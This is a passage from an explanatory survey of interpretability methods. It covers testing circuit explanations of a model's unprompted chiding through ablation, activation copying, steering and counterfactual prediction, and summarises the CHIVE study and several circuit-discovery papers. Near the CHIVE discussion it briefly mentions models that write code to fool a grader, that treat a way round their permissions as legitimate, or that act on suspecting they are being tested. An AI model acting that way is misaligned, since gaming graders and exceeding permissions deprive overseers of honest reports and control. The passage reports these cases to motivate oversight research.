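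Position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position, and with orders of magnitude fewer for dates. The automatic schemas that used information about influential tokens worked about as well as the human ones, and slightly better for indirect objects in Llama.

All three tasks have single-token answers, so this work makes prompts easier to compare but does not explain longer outputs. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. The method still adds up scores within each span, so effects can cancel there as they did across the whole prompt.

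### A proposal for the birthday example

We could combine these methods to study chiding, though this procedure is untested. We would first search a large collection of the model's own replies with a turn-averaged feature for critical speech, which could find possible reproaches whatever their wording. A judge would have to check them, since the feature might also be active when a user had asked for a stern letter.

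Next, we would resample each chain of thought to find the sentence where the rate of chiding changes most. On the birthday prompt, this might be "This user keeps letting her down." For a user who has missed a dentist's appointment, it might be "They clearly don't take this seriously." We could then label the spans that the examples share: the user's mistake, the sign that it has happened before, the request, and the sentence where the rate changes most. "Again" in one prompt and "for the third time this year" in another would have the same label despite their different lengths.

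Finally, we would score the edges between these spans and average the scores over the prompts. The target should be the rate of chiding, which we could attribute with policy gradients. If the same heads carried information from the sign of repetition to the decisive sentence in most prompts, they would be good candidates for part of a shared circuit. To trace these heads to features, we would need a per-token or nested SAE, since a turn-averaged one discards token positions.

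Some prompts would not fit this scheme. "Once again, I forgot my sister's birthday" puts the sign of repetition before the mistake, so it would need a separate schema. If the rate of chiding rose gradually throughout the reasoning, as the rate of wrong answers did after the professor's hint, there would be no decisive sentence to label.

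## Testing whether an explanation of a behaviour is right

Suppose one of these methods gives us a candidate explanation for the chiding, in which the word "again" activates a feature for repeated mistakes, attention heads carry its effect to the end of the apology, and a blame feature there makes a reproach likely. Say the circuit has 30 features. We can test the explanation by removing the circuit to see whether the chiding stops, activating it to see whether chiding starts, and checking whether the explanation predicts what the model does on changed prompts. A wrong explanation can pass any one of these tests, so it helps to know what each one shows.

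### Removing the circuit

If the model needs the circuit in order to chide, ablating it should make chiding rarer. Researchers call this a test of necessity. Imagine that ablating the 30 features lowers the rate of chiding from 30% to 6%. (All results for the birthday prompt are still invented.)

Ablating any 30 features might have disrupted the model enough to lower the rate to 6%, so we need to repeat the experiment with random sets of 30. These sets should contain features that are about as active as the candidates, at the same positions. Drawing them from the whole dictionary would make the comparison too easy, because nearly all of its features are inactive on this prompt and ablating them changes almost nothing. If none of 100 matched sets brings the rate below 20%, general disruption probably doesn't explain the fall to 6%.

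We should also check behaviours that the ablation shouldn't affect. If the model no longer writes a decent apology, we have probably damaged it. Li and colleagues may have done this when they silenced neurons in Llama and its accuracy fell below chance. If the model still writes a decent apology but can't write a stern letter on request, the circuit probably supports critical language in general, not just the decision to chide.

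Suppose removing a circuit reduces how often a behaviour occurs from 30% to 20% of completions. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, we need about 290 completions with the circuit and 290 without it. For a rarer behaviour that falls from 1% to 0.5%, we need about 4,700 of each.

If ablating a circuit weakens the behaviour only slightly, the circuit may still matter, because a backup may take over, as in GPT-2 small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares such redundancy to overdetermination, where each of several causes is enough by itself. If we suspect a backup, we can ablate it together with the circuit.

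Even if ablating the circuit greatly reduces the behaviour, part of the mechanism may remain. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose a stricter test, checking whether the ablated model's score on each prompt is statistically independent of the full model's. If the ablated model still chides 6% of the time on average, mostly on the prompts where the full model chides most, something outside the circuit must still be responding to the same cues.

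### Activating the circuit

A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. For tasks with one-token answers, researchers usually test this by keeping the circuit and ablating everything else. For a multi-token behaviour such as a reproach, the circuit would also have to include the components that handle grammar and spelling, which is the same drawback as with learning a mask.

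A more practical test uses a second prompt on which the model rarely chides. If the user writes "I forgot my sister's birthday today", the model might chide in 5% of completions. We can record the 30 features' activations on the original prompt, copy them into the run with "today", and sample completions. If the rate rises to 25%, the circuit accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points by which the two prompts' rates differ. Copying 30 other features that also differ between the prompts should raise the rate much less, and the apology should stay the same.

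Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits for simpler tasks. To test sufficiency, they checked whether the circuit and the full model were equally likely to outperform each other on a given prompt. To test for unnecessary connections, they compared the effect of removing each connection with that of removing one they had added at random. Two circuits that researchers had written into a model by hand passed both of these tests and the independence test. None of the four circuits discovered in trained models passed all three, and the well-known ones for indirect objects and for later years passed none. The tests are demanding, and Shi and colleagues stress that the discovered circuits were still far from random. But the circuit for indirect objects is evidently an approximation, even though its task has a one-word answer.

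### Steering through an unusual route

Steering is also a test of sufficiency, but a feature that is inactive on the birthday prompt can pass it without having contributed to the original 30%. Steering with an active feature can mislead us too. Suppose the model has an inactive feature for strict teachers, and the blame feature's direction overlaps slightly with the teacher feature's input direction, so that each unit of blame adds 0.1 to the teacher feature's input. At its normal activation of 4, the blame feature adds 0.4, well below the teacher feature's threshold of 3. If we steer with a strength of 40, it adds 4 and the teacher feature becomes active. The completions now contain plenty of reproaches, but many of them come from the teacher feature, which was inactive before we steered.

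Copying activations from a real run reduces this risk because it keeps each feature within its normal range. We can also block the later steps of the proposed circuit while steering. If the reproaches continue when we block the heads that supposedly carry the signal, steering is working by another route. Comparing the effects of removal and activation helps as well:

| Removing the features | Activating them | Likely interpretation |
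|---|---|---|
| less chiding | more chiding | they are part of the normal cause |
| less chiding | no change | the model needs them, but they are not enough |
| no change | more chiding | they are an unused route or have a backup |
| no change | no change | they are not involved, or the samples are too few |

By this standard, there is good evidence of what the "provocative" feature that OpenAI's researchers found by attribution can do, but less evidence of how much it normally affects the model's behaviour.

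### Predicting what happens on changed prompts

An explanation should also help us predict the model's behaviour on prompts we have not tried. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Predictions are most informative where a rival explanation leads to different ones. Suppose someone else thinks that the model chides because the user has neglected a relative, and that "again" is irrelevant:

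| Change to the prompt | If repetition is the cause | If neglecting a relative is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "again" becomes "today" | less chiding | no change |
| the birthday becomes a dentist's appointment | no change | less chiding |
| "again" becomes "for the third time this year" | no change | no change |
| "sister" becomes "brother" | no change | no change |

Only the first two changes can distinguish between the explanations, but the last two can show that both are wrong. It is best to write the predictions down before sampling, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards why the dentist's appointment was different.

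Successful predictions show that we have found which parts of the prompt matter, but not that the 30 features are the mechanism, because we could have guessed the importance of "again" just from reading the prompt. To find out whether looking inside the model helped, we have to compare our predictions with those of someone who only read the transcript.

### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made this comparison on a large scale. They built CHIVE, an automated system that finds unexpected behaviours and tests what causes them:

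1. A target model writes 30 responses to each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes/no question that defines it.
3. An agent based on the same model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. It collects 30 new responses for each edit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response.
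4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the system keeps only those that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called "randomNum(max, min)". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

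Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the written explanations may be partly wrong. From these measurements, they made claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by 15 or less. They left out edits with effects in between, which makes sense because a rate of 30% measured on 30 responses has a standard error of about 8 points. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had thought those edits worth testing.

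A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations on a chosen part of the transcript
- a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes the activation at each chosen token in ordinary language
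- an SAE, which lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token with a short label for each

None of the tools helped. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
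| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more tool calls or showing more tokens made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictor did use the tools' output, and it sometimes helped. Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". Based on the transcript, the predictor attributed this explanation to the surrounding code. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation throughout and included nothing specific to the surrounding code, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would give the same explanation for the snippet alone.

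In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor suspected this at first, but the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter.

The NLA tended to lead Opus to conclude that an edit would have no effect. This raised Opus's accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%. The gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

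Karvonen and colleagues attribute the result mainly to missing causal links in the descriptions. The tools almost always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely said that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, the NLA descriptions that the predictor requested stated the causal link in only three. Weaker hints were more common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript. On the birthday prompt, such a tool might report "repeated mistake" at "again" and "blame" after the apology, but we would still have to guess whether the repetition caused the blame.

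Similar tools have helped investigators find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. In those cases, the activations often contain a concept that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, and an investigator can look for it. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it does not stand out.

### What CHIVE leaves open

Predicting the result of the edit has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can run the target model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues see the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. They did not let the predictor steer the model or patch its activations, because that would come close to running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to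 predict without these interventions, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those in system cards. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly than one that makes a coding mistake. System cards also often describe what a model believed, which can be worth knowing even if the belief's effects are uncertain. But these descriptions often imply that the belief affected what the model did. If a model "viewed" a way round its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring because we assume it would otherwise have stopped. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could see in the transcript.

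One defence of the tools is that researchers can use them to generate hypotheses, then test those with other experiments. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples, including the reply in Russian, the misreported tool result and the planned rhyme. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. Each model gave the right explanation among its first three in at least 60% of attempts at each example. These results may overstate how easy the causes were to guess, because the rhyme result had been public since 2025 and could have been in the models' training data.

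The tools did not include an attribution method. The SAE listed active features without estimating their effects, so the predictor had nothing like an attribution graph. Adding an attribution method would be interesting because it estimates the effect of a change without making it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not be enough for causal claims, which may require access to weights or circuits. They also think it possible that the activations contain the information but current tools fail to extract it, so CHIVE does not settle whether circuits are needed.

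The researchers also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus reading the same transcripts. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same data about one of the two, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that a model could use private knowledge of its own workings.

CHIVE's approach suits chiding well because its yes/no questions can cover many wordings and its screening step can search for a chosen kind of behaviour. An investigation costs only one or two dollars in calls to Opus. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses the pipeline to generate training data about a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. The thresholds would have to change for the birthday prompt, though. A 30% rate of chiding is just enough to pass the screening, but an edit that stopped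 the chiding altogether would move the rate by only 30 points, too few for a claim about that edit to count as true.

### Does a behaviour have one circuit?

So far we have assumed that there is a single circuit to test. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that the usual methods return one circuit even when there are two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an equal number of problems from an unrelated task, entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them.

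They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by averaging attribution scores over all prompts and keeping the top 5% of connections. On a scale where 1 means that a circuit matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit, the results were:

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
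| both tasks mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's high scores as an explanation of both tasks didn't show that it was mostly two circuits combined. Of its connections, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity binding circuit and 28% with both.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote several versions of each task, such as sentences with two or three people, and found a separate circuit for each version. They tested whether the circuits also worked on one another's prompts, for 136 pairs across three models:

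| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. The totals depend largely on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Transfer in only one direction is also ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. The strongest evidence of different mechanisms is the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers.

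The researchers suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits, to avoid mixing mechanisms. This grouping separated different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, it largely separated the two versions in all seven of the clearest pairs, though the researchers had set the number of groups in advance. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

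### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, conversely, circuits that look different may do the same thing. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model has to write "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

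In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections on average, and circuits from the same band shared 39%. The low overlap between bands is therefore not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

To find out what the differences meant, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band where ACDC had found the added connections and by 73 points on the others. The connections that had seemed specialised were therefore useful for words of any frequency. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all the full circuits' accuracy.

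To check whether the method would have missed a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules shared only 21% of their connections, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

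They also found that a common way of testing circuits can make an incomplete circuit seem sufficient. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had rejected, and this restores parts the circuit is missing. Keeping these connections raised the accuracy of the core shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

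Circuits that transfer in only one direction may still share a mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rarer words' circuits being larger, and swapping the model's internal states between frequency bands barely affected its answers. Size cannot explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, since they compared circuits of equal size, but those circuits may also share a mechanism.

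Both papers scored a single next token on simple tasks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether bands use the same connections at different token positions. Chiding is a much broader category than those tasks. A model might use largely different mechanisms to scold one user for forgetting a birthday and another for drinking too much.

Suppose a model chides forgetful users and drinkers 30% of the time each. Ablating one circuit lowers the rate to 4% for forgetful users but leaves it at 30% for drinkers. Ablating another lowers it to 17% for both. Both ablations give an average of 17%, so a test of necessity that uses only the average cannot distinguish a circuit that explains nearly all the chiding of forgetful users from one that explains about half the chiding of each group.

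We would therefore need to report results separately for each kind of prompt and test each circuit on the other kinds. If the circuit for forgetful users also explained the reproaches to drinkers, we could treat both as one behaviour, even if two searches had found different connections. If neither circuit explained the model's responses to the other kind of prompt, we should stop looking for a single circuit for chiding and explain the two kinds separately. But we could not keep dividing the prompts indefinitely, because we cannot use a circuit that explains only one prompt to predict what the model will do on the next.
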